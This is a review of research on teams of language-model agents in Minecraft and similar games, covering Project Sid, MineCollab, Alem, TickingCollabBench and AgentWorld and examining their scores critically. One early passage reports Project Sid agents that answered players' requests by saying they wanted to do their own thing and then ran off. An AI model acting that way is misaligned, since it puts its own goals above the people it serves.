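Ahn and colleagues' list of limitations is more cautious than the launch publicity. Their agents could not see and reasoned poorly about space, so they had trouble navigating and building structures together. They also lacked strong drives such as survival and curiosity. Because the underlying models had learned from human writing, the simulations could not show a society inventing democracy or money from scratch.

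All the results date from 2024 and depend on the models available then. Ahn and colleagues say that models older than GPT-4o were worse than it at collecting items, and far stronger models have appeared since. The limits on the agents' skill may therefore be out of date, and later experiments such as Civ50, a society of fifty agents from October 2026, are a better guide to what current models can do. The researchers wrote the tax law themselves, and using a newer model would not change that.

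*1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, a later BBC Science Focus article, describes a problem that matters more for coordination. Groups of agents sometimes fell into endless loops of polite agreement, or kept chasing goals they could not reach. The team had to add mechanisms to break these loops, which Yang said was necessary to make sure the society "wouldn't collapse". The agents were agreeing instead of working, much as agents in the S-Agents network passed the pickaxe job to one another instead of doing it. The loops also bear on the claim of autonomy, because some of the society's stability came from engineers who had watched earlier versions fail. Neither account reports how often the mechanisms were needed, so it is impossible to tell how long the agents would have kept going without them.

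Members of the public who played with the agents found them too independent. Yang recalled that an agent would respond to a request by saying it wanted to do its own thing, then run away. BBC Science Focus compares this to the paperclip maximiser, a machine imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that pursues its goal of making paperclips until it has turned all matter on Earth into them. A simpler explanation is that Altera had built the agents to generate their own goals and gave those goals too much weight relative to players' wishes. The company has since renamed itself Fundamental Research Labs and turned to office software, including an agent that works in spreadsheets.

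These agents no longer had the fault that PIANO was meant to fix, which was saying one thing and doing another, as when Abby promised Bob a pickaxe and then wandered off. An agent that says it will do its own thing and then leaves is acting consistently. That consistency helps others plan around it but does not make it more willing to help.

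## MineCollab, 2025: scored tasks for teams of two to five agents

Ahn and colleagues did not measure whether dividing the work helped the villagers of Project Sid. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks, makes it easier to tell whether a team succeeded. In 2025, White and colleagues published a benchmark called MineCollab, in which teams of two to five agents cook meals, craft items and build from blueprints. They concluded that communication was the main obstacle to good teamwork, because agents did up to 15 per cent worse when they had to explain detailed plans to one another. Their figures support the weaker claim that the agents needed to communicate, but that their tools, their memory and the size of the job also held them back.

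### The MINDcraft platform

MineCollab, like Civ50, runs on MINDcraft, which started as open-source software for casual play. MINDcraft has a library of 47 commands, and an agent can write its own JavaScript when none of them fits. The construction tasks rely on this code-writing, and the project's instructions, *MineCollab & Running tasks*, recommend running them in an isolated container to avoid damage to the computer.

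An agent talks by using a command that opens a conversation with one named teammate. The teammate can reply, ignore the message, carry on working or speak to someone else. If both agents are in the middle of an action, such as placing blocks, the harness pauses the conversation until they finish. If only one is busy, the harness slows the conversation down. Without these delays, agents could exchange a dozen messages before either had placed a block.

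Each agent enters the world with instructions to start a conversation immediately, work with the others and share resources, and its general prompt includes an instruction not to refuse requests. As with other shared-goal tasks, the scores therefore measure ability to cooperate, not willingness. One of the 47 commands attacks another player until they die or run away. The model is told in the command's description that this is just a game and causes no real-life harm, so an attack on a teammate would also reveal little about the model's attitude to harm.

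### How the tasks divide knowledge and materials

In the cooking tasks, the team has to cook every dish on a short list and usually put them all in one agent's inventory. The agents start on a farm that has every ingredient, a furnace, a smoker and a crafting table. An agent with all the recipes could in principle cook the whole meal alone, although White and colleagues say that all their tasks require at least two agents. A run with a single agent would have shown how much a second one adds.

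A variant called Hell's Kitchen makes the agents depend on each other by dividing the recipes between them. One agent has to bake a cake but has only the recipe for a baked potato, while its partner has to make the potato and may hold the recipe for the cake. Each has to ask the other for instructions.

The crafting tasks divide the materials among the agents. In one of the simplest, one agent starts with pink dye and the other with black wool, and they have 300 seconds to produce pink wool. Harder tasks, such as making a compass, take several steps. In some of them, White and colleagues also prevent an agent from using the command that returns a full crafting plan, so it has to get the plan from a teammate.

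Teams score 1 or 0 on cooking and crafting tasks, so a team that has prepared everything for a cake except the egg gets 0, the same as a team that never started.

The construction tasks divide materials and tools among the agents so that none can complete the blueprint alone. If a building has a stone base and a wooden roof, for example, one agent can work with stone and the other with wood. Teams get partial credit on these tasks. White and colleagues describe the score as based on edit distance, a measure of how far the building is from the blueprint, but their notes on the software describe it as the share of the blueprint's blocks that the team has filled in.

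### Scoring a small house

Suppose the blueprint for such a house contains 100 blocks, 60 of stone and 40 of planks. Andy has the stone, Jill has the planks, and they have ten minutes, the basic time limit for construction.

1. Andy and Jill tell each other what they are carrying and agree that Andy will build the base and Jill the roof.
2. Andy asks for the first level of the blueprint and receives a list of missing blocks with their coordinates.
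3. Andy walks to the first position, places a stone and checks the list again. Jill does the same for the roof.
4. When time runs out, Andy has 54 stones in the right places and Jill has 12 planks. The score is 66 out of 100, or 0.66.

If Jill clears away 30 of Andy's stones just before the end, the score falls to 0.36. The score would be the same if Andy had placed 36 stones and Jill had done nothing, so one can't tell from the score alone whether a team destroyed much of its own work or a single agent did a modest amount. Andy could even have scored 0.60 alone by placing all the stone, without communicating with Jill.

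White and colleagues describe one agent laying a layer of stone and the others completely destroying it, and their project page includes a video of the same thing happening to a church. They saw agents undo earlier work more often when they had more to remember. Since the agents shared a goal, this looks like a failure to keep track of the plan. In AgentVerse, by contrast, damaging the village library helped the team get its books.

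The low scores may also reflect how slowly the agents built. In one log, an agent receives a list of more than two dozen missing blocks, walks to the first position, places one piece of terracotta and then asks its partner whether it needs help. Because each move and each block takes a separate command, building a house can take longer than the time limit even if the two agents never get in each other's way.

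### The scores

White and colleagues tested the models on 90 cooking tasks, 100 crafting tasks and 30 construction tasks. The table shows the percentage of cooking and crafting tasks completed and the average percentage score for construction tasks.

| Model | Cooking | Crafting | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 47 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 17 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 16 | 19 |
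| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 18 | 28 | 20 |

The project page lists a cooking score of 63 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, which would put it level with Claude. This is probably a misprint, because the overall score on the same page is consistent only with a cooking score of 36 per cent.

Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled to place more than 40 per cent of the blocks in the construction tasks. More complicated blueprints made little difference to its average, which was 37 per cent on buildings with the fewest materials and 38 per cent on those with the most. GPT-4o's average fell from 37 to 27 per cent over the same range, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 21 to 14 per cent.

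All of these models date from 2024, so the scores describe early agents. Newer models still often fail at collaborative tasks. *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long collaborative tasks, reports success rates between 0 and 60 per cent in construction for Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek R1-70B. These are mostly small models, and the tasks differ from MineCollab's, so the figures do not show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do on MineCollab.

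### What fine-tuning changed

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to teach a model teamwork by example. White and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B attempt a separate set of training tasks and kept its successful runs, including 103 of 635 in cooking and 158 of 1,645 in crafting. For construction, they kept the best-scoring quarter. They then fine-tuned the much smaller Llama 3 8B on these runs, training it further to imitate the actions in them. The training and test tasks used different recipes and blueprints so that the small model could not just memorise the answers.

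The small model's success rate rose from almost zero to 18 per cent in cooking and 28 per cent in crafting. It did better in crafting than the model it had learned from, perhaps because its training examples included only that model's successes. It matched that model in construction.

The fine-tuned model did not learn to pass on recipes reliably. In a set of two-agent cooking tasks, it completed 42 per cent when both agents had the recipes they needed, 17 per cent when one agent lacked them, and none when both lacked them. It had become a more capable player, and possibly a better teammate in simple cases, but it failed when each agent needed the other to explain a recipe.

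### Why larger teams did worse

White and colleagues found that success in cooking and crafting fell from as much as 90 per cent with two agents to less than 30 per cent with five. In theory, more agents should make such tasks easier because they can work in parallel.

They attribute the fall to the growing burden of coordination. In a team of four, two agents may both make the rabbit stew, another may use up the milk needed for the cake, and several may need the furnace at once.

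The larger teams also seem to have had larger tasks. In the examples that White and colleagues give, two agents make two dishes, three agents make three, and four agents make three or four. One missing dish means a score of zero, so each extra dish makes failure more likely. If a pair succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its two dishes succeed independently, each dish succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. Five such dishes would all succeed about 77 per cent of the time. Assuming that the 90 and the 30 per cent come from the same model, this would explain some of the fall but not most of it.

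The rule limiting conversations to two agents could account for some of the rest. Five agents form ten pairs, but at most two pairs can talk at once. To tell everyone it has the milk, an agent needs four separate conversations, and it may have used the milk before the last one. In the failed run where Andy asked the wrong teammate for sugar cane, a shared channel would have let Bob answer that it had the cane. White and colleagues could have measured this effect by running the same teams with a shared channel like the one in S-Agents.

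### Is communication the bottleneck?

The figure of 15 per cent comes from comparisons in which White and colleagues withheld plans from some of the agents. They gave the agents full access to the crafting plan in 14 of 25 crafting tasks and partial access in the other 11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 12 of the 14 tasks with full access (86 per cent) and 8 of the 11 with partial access (73 per cent). The difference of 13 percentage points is 15 per cent of the full-access rate, which may be how the figure was calculated. One more success with partial access would have raised the 73 per cent to 82 and removed most of the difference.

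The other models did not all follow the same pattern. GPT-4o fell from 5 of 14 to 3 of 11, while Llama 3.3 70B and the fine-tuned model did very slightly better with partial access. The cooking results vary even more. White and colleagues give them as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of completed tasks:

| Model | Both agents have their recipes (12 tasks) | One agent lacks them (12 tasks) | Both agents lack them (6 tasks) |
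|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 5 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-4o had its best success rate, 83 per cent, when both agents lacked the recipes they needed. White and colleagues' own results contradict their statement that having to communicate plans lowered performance for all models in both kinds of task. The best evidence for their view is that Claude and the fine-tuned model declined steadily in cooking. *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, a later version of the paper, repeats the claim that performance dropped by up to 15 per cent.

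A different test shows that communication was necessary. White and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on crafting tasks, removing one part of the harness at a time. Success was 36 per cent with the full harness, 12 per cent without memory, 12 per cent without the sample dialogues in the prompts, and zero without communication. Agents that cannot talk are bound to fail when one has the dye and the other has the wool, but this does not show that poor communication is the main reason why agents that can talk fail nearly two thirds of the time. Researchers ran fuller tests of communication in 2026.

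The length of the plans could instead explain the effect of withholding them, since a recipe with many steps is harder to carry out as well as to explain. The crafting results only partly support this. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 38 per cent on the simplest recipes to 17 per cent on the deepest, but Claude's rose slightly, from 77 to 83 per cent. With only six tasks at the deepest level, neither change is strong evidence.

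The logs give better reasons to suspect the tools. In one run, two agents had to make a bookshelf, which requires three books. One agent had two and the other had one. But the command that returns a crafting plan checks only one agent's inventory, so it reported a shortage of wood, sugar cane and rabbit hide, and the agents went to search for them. White and colleagues interpret this as the agents failing to understand that they could share. That is fair, but a command that counted both inventories would have made the mistake much less likely.

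Handing over items was unreliable too. In another bookshelf run, Andy tried to give Jill four planks, but the harness reported that Jill never received them. Andy did hand over two books, then tried to ask for them back by using the command for giving items with its own name as the recipient. The prompts may have caused some of the agents' confusion. In one sample dialogue that White and colleagues wrote for them, an agent with ten logs hears that its teammate has ten stones. It then gives the teammate the stones, which it does not have, and the teammate thanks it.

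Some failures came from poor communication. In one task, two agents, Andy and Jill, had to make a campfire. Andy had the plan and Jill had the coal. Andy mentioned Jill's coal but never asked for it, and Jill, who could not see the plan, decided that they needed charcoal and started trying to make some.

Researchers could find out how common each kind of failure is by having the harness send the missing plan word for word in a message that appears to come from the teammate. If success returned to the level of teams with full access, poor explanations would be the cause. If it stayed low, the agents would be failing to carry out a plan they had received, and better communication would do little to help.

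### Pairs of agents and pairs of people

MineCollab has no human teams, so its scores do not show how hard people would find the tasks or how they would talk while doing them. Hirota and Higashinaka (2025), in *Investigating Feasibility of Large Language Model Agent Collaboration in Minecraft*, compared pairs of agents with pairs of people on a more open task, designing and building a garden that was both unusual and beautiful. The partners had no recipe or blueprint, so they had to agree on what they wanted.

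Hirota and Higashinaka tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 gardens each, and took 20 human dialogues from an earlier collection. All conversations were in Japanese. The agents took turns, and on each turn could speak, place or remove blocks, pass, or declare the garden finished. Each agent had a description of an ideal garden to aim for. A total of 218 online raters judged the gardens and dialogues on seven-point scales.

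The agents sent more and longer messages than people did. Human pairs exchanged an average of 25 messages per garden, compared with 43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 89 for GPT-4o. The agents also redid more of their work. For gardens of roughly similar size, pairs running on DeepSeek-V3 placed 779 blocks and removed 624, while people placed 340 and removed 234.

The extra talk did not produce better-looking gardens. Raters gave the human gardens 5.08 for beauty, compared with 4.40 for the best agents' gardens, which were built using Gemini. DeepSeek-V3 almost equalled people on uniqueness, with 5.14 against 5.15. Gemini's dialogues scored above the human ones for naturalness and for how actively partners expressed opinions. They scored slightly lower for reaching agreement, at 4.78 against 4.83, and the other four models scored between 4.13 and 4.65. *AgentWorld* also reports that more communication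 does not mean better collaboration.

Hirota and Higashinaka also sorted all the messages into eleven groups by meaning. One group, short expressions of approval such as "That sounds great!", contained 48 per cent of the human messages and none of the agents'. They conclude that people build a shared understanding by briefly confirming each other's ideas, whereas agents keep making new proposals without responding to the last one.

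The contrast is real but probably smaller than 48 to zero. The sorting put each message into only one group, but agents sometimes combined approval with a proposal. In one Gemini dialogue, an agent welcomed the idea of a glass enclosure and suggested a height for it in the same message. Agents could also agree by acting. When one GPT-4o agent proposed starting with a cobblestone path, its partner placed cobblestone without replying, which a person might well have taken as agreement.

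The harness also encouraged this style. Its prompt instructed agents to use messages to offer thoughtful suggestions or ideas about changes to the garden. Agents also had to choose between speaking and building on each turn, so saying "Sounds good" meant giving up a chance to place blocks. Hirota and Higashinaka could test how much the harness matters by removing the request for suggestions and letting agents add a short reply to any building action. If the agents still rarely confirmed each other's ideas, the habit would come from the models.

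The comparison leaves out much of what makes teamwork in Minecraft difficult. The agents kept getting stuck on obstacles in the actual game, so Hirota and Higashinaka gave them no bodies and applied the agents' changes directly to a simulated plot. No agent had to find materials, carry them or meet its partner. Even without these difficulties, the agents needed about two to four times as many messages as people did. The study did not pair agents with people, so it is unknown whether a human partner's short replies would make the agents converse more efficiently or whether the person would have to read through all their proposals.

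## Alem and TickingCollabBench, 2026: measuring coordination apart from individual skill

A team of agents can fail to bake a cake because none of them can find an egg, or because each capable agent leaves the egg to another. MineCollab would score zero in both cases, although a stronger model or better commands would help the first team and the second needs a better way of dividing the work. White and colleagues blamed communication for much of the poor teamwork they saw, but their success rates don't separate poor coordination from a lack of individual skill.

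Two benchmarks from June 2026 try to measure coordination separately from individual skill. Alem gives one score for what agents achieve individually and another for what they achieve by acting together. TickingCollabBench runs the same tasks with the game paused and in real time, and compares the agents with a planner that knows the state of the whole game world.

### How Alem generates coordination tasks

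Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) introduced Alem in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. It is a survival game in which a forager, a miner and a warrior gather materials, craft tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. They built it on Craftax rather than Minecraft. Craftax has similar rules but is much simpler, and it runs fast enough for a billion steps of training on one graphics processor in under two days. Every agent picks one action per turn and the game waits for all of them, so agents aren't penalized for thinking slowly.

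In each new game, Alem randomly turns some of the trees, ores, monsters and building sites into coordination tasks. A synchronous task requires two or three agents to act on the same target in the same turn. For example, a tree may require three agents to stand on different sides of it, face it and strike at once. An agent standing between a teammate and the tree takes the blow instead. In a handover task, one agent starts the job and another must finish it within a few turns.

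Some synchronous tasks give no reward to an agent acting alone. Others let an agent try alone but give a bonus for acting together, much as Mob Chase let an agent leave for a small reward or stay for a larger shared one. These requirements change with every game, so agents cannot memorise them.

Alem also uses soft specialisation. Any agent can attempt any job, but only the specialist always succeeds. The others succeed with probability 1 − α, where α is the difficulty setting and equals 0.3 on Easy, 0.6 on Medium and 0.9 on Hard. On Hard, a warrior who tries to craft a pickaxe has a one in ten chance of success. A higher α also makes more tasks require the whole team and shortens the longest handover window, from 17 turns on Easy to 6 on Hard. The map and the number of coordination tasks stay the same, so a lower score on Hard is not due to a harder map.

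Agents in Alem receive a text description that lists each nearby object that needs teamwork, the number of agents it requires and the action they must take. Alem therefore tests whether agents can carry out a joint action more than whether they recognise the need for one.

### Separate scores for playing and coordinating

An agent can earn up to 217 points for ordinary achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, and up to 159 for joint ones. Tessera and colleagues call these base reward and coordination reward, and report each as a percentage of its maximum. They tested 13 language models, each in a team of three copies of itself, without training on the game. The models averaged about 6 per cent of the total reward at every difficulty.

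That average stayed flat because most of the language models completed so few joint tasks that stricter requirements could hardly lower their scores, so it is not a sign of robust teamwork. Agents that Tessera and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning did drop, as one would expect, from 21 per cent on Easy to 15 per cent on Hard.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the language models. On Hard it earned 17.5 per cent of the coordination reward, compared with 17.6 per cent for reinforcement-learning agents trained for a billion steps. The two may be less close than these figures suggest, because Gemini's comes from only ten games and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13.5 to 21.5 per cent. Both teams failed to earn more than four fifths of the coordination reward.

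GPT-5.4's results show most clearly why separate scores are useful. On Hard, its base reward was 11.8 per cent, close to Gemini's 13.8, but its coordination reward was only 4.2 per cent. A GPT-5.4 agent earned about 26 points for ordinary achievements and 7 for joint ones, while a Gemini agent earned about 30 and 28. With only a single total, readers could see that GPT-5.4 came second, but not that it trailed Gemini mainly on joint achievements.

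GPT-5.4's agents did help their teammates. They made an average of 49 trades per run, more than any other model's agents and well above the 29 made by Gemini's. But agents in Alem can give items to teammates from any distance, so they don't need to meet or time their trades carefully. Reviving a fallen teammate requires walking over to them, and GPT-5.4's agents did this only half as often as Gemini's.

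A low coordination score could also mean that agents can coordinate but choose not to. The prompt tells them to stay alive and collect as many achievements as possible, and an agent might decide that a joint task is not worth walking to. Tessera and colleagues could test this by telling GPT-5.4's agents to put joint tasks first. If the score rose to Gemini's level, that would show the agents could already coordinate.

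The two scores are not fully independent either. Agents need an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond together, so agents that play poorly lose points on both. The informative cases are therefore models that play well but coordinate badly. Coordinating well but playing badly means less, because the two percentages have different maximums. Several weaker models had a higher percentage for coordination than for base reward, but so did the trained agents on Easy.

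Tessera and colleagues tested how much difficulty the group adds by running one model, Gemma 4 31B, in four versions of the same world. Its base reward was 12.8 per cent alone, 11.4 with teammates, 10.1 with soft specialisation as well, and 7.3 in full Alem on Hard. Some of the drop comes directly from the rules, because a single agent can't get wood from a tree that needs three. The intermediate scores are also too close together to show which addition lowered the reward most.

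Tessera and colleagues also mixed Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Gemma in one team. Its total score was within 0.1 percentage points of the average for the three models' own teams, which is about 10.7 per cent. Gemini's own team scored 15.4 per cent. They suggest that mixed teams may face extra problems because their members communicate and plan differently. The result shows that one strong member did not raise the others' scores, but it does not show that mixing caused extra problems. The team score is an average over its agents, so it would be the same if each agent had earned what it earned among its own copies.

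### Removing messages, notes and reasoning

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the harness for the best commercial model and the best openly available model. Normally an agent can broadcast a message of up to 400 characters with each action and write private notes that it sees again on later turns. The table gives the percentages on Hard.

| Version | Gemini, base | Gemini, coordination | Gemma, base | Gemma, coordination |
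|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 13.8 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| No messages | 11.6 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| No private notes | 13.6 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Less reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 10.3 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

Without messages, Gemini agents in Alem kept making progress individually and lost little of their base reward, but they lost more than two thirds of their coordination reward. This is better evidence that messages help agents act together than MineCollab's test without communication, which made some tasks impossible, while Alem's agents could still see where their teammates were.

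The messages were mostly announcements and instructions. About three quarters of Gemini's contained a command, fewer than 2 per cent a question, and around 5 per cent an acknowledgement such as "got it" or "sounds good". Hirota and Higashinaka's garden-designing agents hardly ever sent such brief replies. In Alem, too, the agents seem to coordinate by telling each other what to do.

Private notes helped Gemini but not Gemma, probably because the two models used them differently. Gemini often wrote plans. In one note, its warrior planned to complete a handover on turn 9, walk west on turn 10 and give wood to a teammate on turn 11, because it expected the teammate to ask for wood by then. Gemma mostly wrote down its position and surroundings, which the harness would provide again anyway. Neither model recorded many past failures.

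Reducing the reasoning lowered both scores for both models, so it affects general play as well as coordination. With less reasoning, Gemini's notes shrank to a third of their length and almost all its turn-by-turn plans disappeared. The change removed much of what had made the notes useful, so the effects in the table cannot simply be added together.

### TickingCollabBench adds deadlines

Alem gives its agents unlimited time to think, but in an ordinary Minecraft world, monsters keep moving while a model composes its answer. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, built TickingCollabBench to measure how much such delays hurt performance. In its tasks, agents have different abilities, no agent can do the whole job alone, the surroundings keep changing, and a late decision can make the team fail.

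The benchmark has three types of task. In one, the agents must work out what disaster is approaching and build a shelter from suitable blocks, such as stone rather than wood against lava, before it arrives. In another, they mine blocks that appear and then vanish after a set time. In the third, they fight a boss monster that keeps summoning helpers. The agents can differ in abilities and equipment, so one may see far but walk slowly, while another is fast but has the wrong tool.

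Yi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft 250 tasks of each type, and a program discarded those that looked impossible. The best plan for such a team is too hard to compute exactly, so the program uses estimates. For a disaster task, it checks that some agent has the right tool and that there are enough blocks and enough time. In one sample task, lava starts spreading at step 30 and advances one block per step across an area 70 blocks long, so it reaches the far end at step 100. As a safety margin, Yi and colleagues required the available time to be at least twice the estimate, so the estimate for gathering and building can be at most 50 steps. They kept 634 of the 750 tasks.

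The printed formula for boss fights multiplies the agents' maximum damage by the margin, so a margin of two would allow fights in which the team can deal only half the damage it needs. This is probably a misprint, because Yi and colleagues report that higher margins remove more tasks, but it leaves some doubt about whether every fight can be won.

To check that a team is necessary, Yi and colleagues divide the time the best single agent would need for all the work by the time available. A result above 1 means that one agent cannot finish in time. The averages are 1.11 for disasters, 1.42 for mining and 1.39 for boss fights. MineCollab's cooking and crafting tasks score higher, at 1.87 and 1.76, so the novelty of TickingCollabBench lies more in its changing surroundings and deadlines than in its need for a team. A task can also need several agents without needing coordination. For example,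 two miners could fill a quota of vanishing blocks without communicating if they happened to choose different blocks.

### Slow thinking and incomplete knowledge

Yi and colleagues tested a centralised team, in which one model received every agent's observations and planned for all of them, and a distributed team, in which each agent planned for itself and negotiated by message. They ran each team both in real time and with the game paused while the models generated their responses.

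They also wrote an oracle, a conventional program with hand-written rules for assigning work. It receives the type, origin and speed of a disaster at the start, and in the other tasks it is notified immediately when a block or monster appears. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-5.1 and by the oracle.

| Task | Centralised, paused | Centralised, real time | Distributed, paused | Distributed, real time | Oracle |
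|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for a crisis | 42 | 15 | 24 | 2 | 91 |
| Mine vanishing blocks | 62 | 5 | 54 | 0 | 80 |
| Raid a boss | 28 | 6 | 40 | 3 | 59 |

Time was by far the largest problem. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also with one central planner, fell from 65 per cent to zero on the mining task. A call to a model took about 20 seconds, while the average time before irreversible failure was 44 seconds for disasters, 33 for mining and 25 for boss fights, so a team could make only one or two decisions before failing. The feasibility check does not account for thinking time, so some of these tasks may have been impossible for any model with such a delay, however well its agents worked together.

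The results with the game paused are better evidence about planning and coordination, but the gap to the oracle does not measure coordination alone, because the oracle also has better information and uses a different planning method. Yi and colleagues could separate these two effects by giving the central language model the oracle's information. If the model then matched the oracle, its earlier shortfall came from incomplete information.

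Comparing the centralised and distributed versions comes closer to isolating the effect of coordinating through conversation, because both use the same model and only one has to negotiate. GPT-5.1 did worse on disasters and mining when its agents had to negotiate, but better on boss fights. Central planning has a drawback too, since the planner waits until every agent has finished its assigned actions before it plans again. An agent in a fight may do better by reacting at once than by following a plan made before the latest monsters appeared.

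Larger teams did better at mining and fighting but tended to do worse at surviving disasters. As in MineCollab, a larger team had more work to do, because it needed a larger shelter. The task also counts as a success only if everyone survives.

### Planning while acting

One response to slow models is to let an agent keep acting while it plans. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent into two processes that run at the same time. The planning process keeps reading the latest observations and team messages and proposes the next action. It puts each proposal in a buffer that holds only one action, so a newer proposal replaces an older one. The acting process normally finishes its current action before taking the next one from the buffer, but the planning process can interrupt it if the situation is urgent.

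The time saved by planning during actions depends on how long the actions last. Suppose an agent needs 20 seconds to plan each of four actions and 30 seconds to carry each one out. Doing everything in turn takes 200 seconds. Planning each later action during the previous one reduces this to 20 + 4 × 30 = 140 seconds. If the actions last only 10 seconds, the total falls from 120 to 90 seconds, because the agent still does most of its planning while no action is running.

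Li and colleagues therefore gave their agents long actions. When a model outputs a command for diamond armour, the harness works out and gathers everything the armour requires, including the wood, stone and iron for the tools. In a single-agent test, removing this feature cut the success rate for making a stone tool from 100 per cent to zero. Much of the system's competence thus comes from conventional software, and the model makes relatively few decisions.

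With the game running in real time, three agents completed all eight collection tasks faster on average than one. Diamond armour took 13.7 minutes instead of 28.3, but a set of iron tools took 7.8 instead of 8.5. The iron tools probably left less work to divide, since most of the steps have to be done in order. These figures measure the benefit of using three times as many agents, not the benefit of planning while acting.

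Li and colleagues ran two other tests of the method. In the first, teams that planned while acting fought teams that planned and acted in turn, with identical equipment and ten fights per team size. The teams that planned while acting had a clear advantage, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to interruptions, which let agents switch targets or stop to heal. In the second, removing parallel planning worsened performance against boss monsters. But faster individual fighters would produce the same results, so these tests are stronger evidence of better reactions than of better coordination.

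The harness also gives all agents a shared memory that it continuously updates with their observations. Removing the memory hurt performance as well. Like VillagerAgent's central component, the shared memory reduces how much the agents have to tell each other.

### Deciding when to speak

Another response is to make agents talk less. Jian, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* that agents often ask for help with problems they could solve alone, which interrupts their own work and their teammates'. The researchers added a gate that decides whether a stuck agent should contact the others.

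The gate uses simple rules for the obvious cases. For the rest, it calculates a score from five factors, each rated from 0 to 3 and multiplied by a weight. It adds the three that favour asking: how critical the blocked step is (*C*), how much easier it would be with help (*R*), and how much later work depends on it (*I*). It then subtracts how easily the agent can solve the problem alone (*L*) and a penalty that rises with earlier requests about the same problem (*H*). The agent may ask if the score is high and stays silent if it is low. If the score falls in between, a separate language model decides from a short summary.

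Suppose the weights are 3 for *C*, 2 for *R*, *I* and *L*, and 1 for *H*, and the agent stays silent at 5 or below and asks at 20 or above. An agent short of planks that it could easily craft might have *C*, *R* and *I* at 1 and *L* at 3, for a score of 3 + 2 + 2 − 6 = 1, so it makes the planks itself. An agent missing a part that holds up the whole building might have *C* and *I* at 3, *R* at 2 and *L* at 0. Its score of 19 falls between the two thresholds, so the language model decides whether to ask. If a teammate says it cannot supply the part, *H* rises and the agent tries something else instead of asking again.

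Jian and colleagues tested the gate on 200 construction runs using MINDcraft. The score, which measures how much of the blueprint the team completed correctly, rose from 21.5 to 32.8 per cent. The number of messages fell from 78 to 11, and actions fell from 184 to 134. The gate also raised the score from 22.0 to 34.6 per cent when added to VillagerAgent on another set of building tasks.

These gains probably overstate what staying silent achieves. Jian and colleagues designed the tasks themselves, and a quarter of the MINDcraft runs involve problems that an agent can solve alone. On MINDcraft's standard tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 31.1 to 35.7 per cent. The agents also received a solver that works through crafting, smelting and collecting when something is missing, which makes them better individual players. Giving the solver to agents that talk freely would show how much of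 the gain comes from the gate. The tests used GPT-4o and an older version of GPT-4, so current models may need less help deciding when to speak.

The result is consistent with Alem's finding that removing all messages greatly reduced performance, because Jian and colleagues' agents still sent 11 messages, presumably including the ones that mattered most. Also, a message in Alem accompanies an action and takes no extra time, whereas a conversation in MINDcraft can interrupt the work of both agents.

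### The same question in AgentWorld

*AgentWorld*, from September 2026, partly checks whether these findings hold elsewhere. It uses Kaetram, an online role-playing game, in which teams of 3 to 20 agents take turns and each agent has its own role and equipment. High-level commands handle walking and fighting so that skill at controlling a character matters less. The four main models are small or older, so the paper tests whether the findings hold in a different game more than whether they hold for stronger models. The best of the four, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52 per cent of the tasks.

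Communication mattered here too. A team of Gemini 3 Flash agents that could not exchange messages had a success rate of 22.9 per cent. A single agent given all the roles and items reached 28.6 per cent, even though it had fewer actions per round. Giving the silent team a plan written by people did not help. Its success rate was then 17.6 per cent, and the agents could not tell each other when the plan went wrong.

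When one agent could read every message and coordinate the others, the team completed 60 per cent of tasks. The gain over an ordinary team is probably smaller than the eight points it appears to be. The percentages for the comparison runs fit a set of about 35 tasks, and an ordinary team completed 54.3 per cent of a set that size. The coordinated team would then have completed two more tasks than the ordinary team, and the silent team two fewer than the single agent.

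Sending more messages did not guarantee success. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task, four times as many as Gemini, and completed 36 per cent of its tasks. Each chat message uses up an agent's turn, and on failed tasks GPT-5 Mini spent 26 per cent of its actions on chat. The largest group of faulty messages that the researchers found in Gemini's runs, 38 per cent, repeated known facts or asked about things already settled.

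*AgentWorld* also tries to measure collaboration separately from success. A language model works backwards from the result and marks each action that contributed to it. The headline finding is that less than a third of Gemini's actions contributed. This figure counts every action in a failed task as useless, so it depends heavily on the success rate it is meant to supplement. On the tasks that Gemini completed, 61 per cent of actions contributed.

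The figures for successful tasks are more informative. Muse-Glimmer-30B, which Meta released in August 2026 and was the newest model tested, completed 38 per cent of the tasks, about as many as GPT-5 Mini. But judging from its overall figure, only about a third of its actions contributed on the tasks it completed, compared with 57 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Muse-Glimmer's wasted actions may come from poor play as well as poor teamwork, since walking to the wrong forest and fetching wood that a teammate already has would both count as useless.

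## Four Gemini agents defeat the Ender Dragon, October 2026

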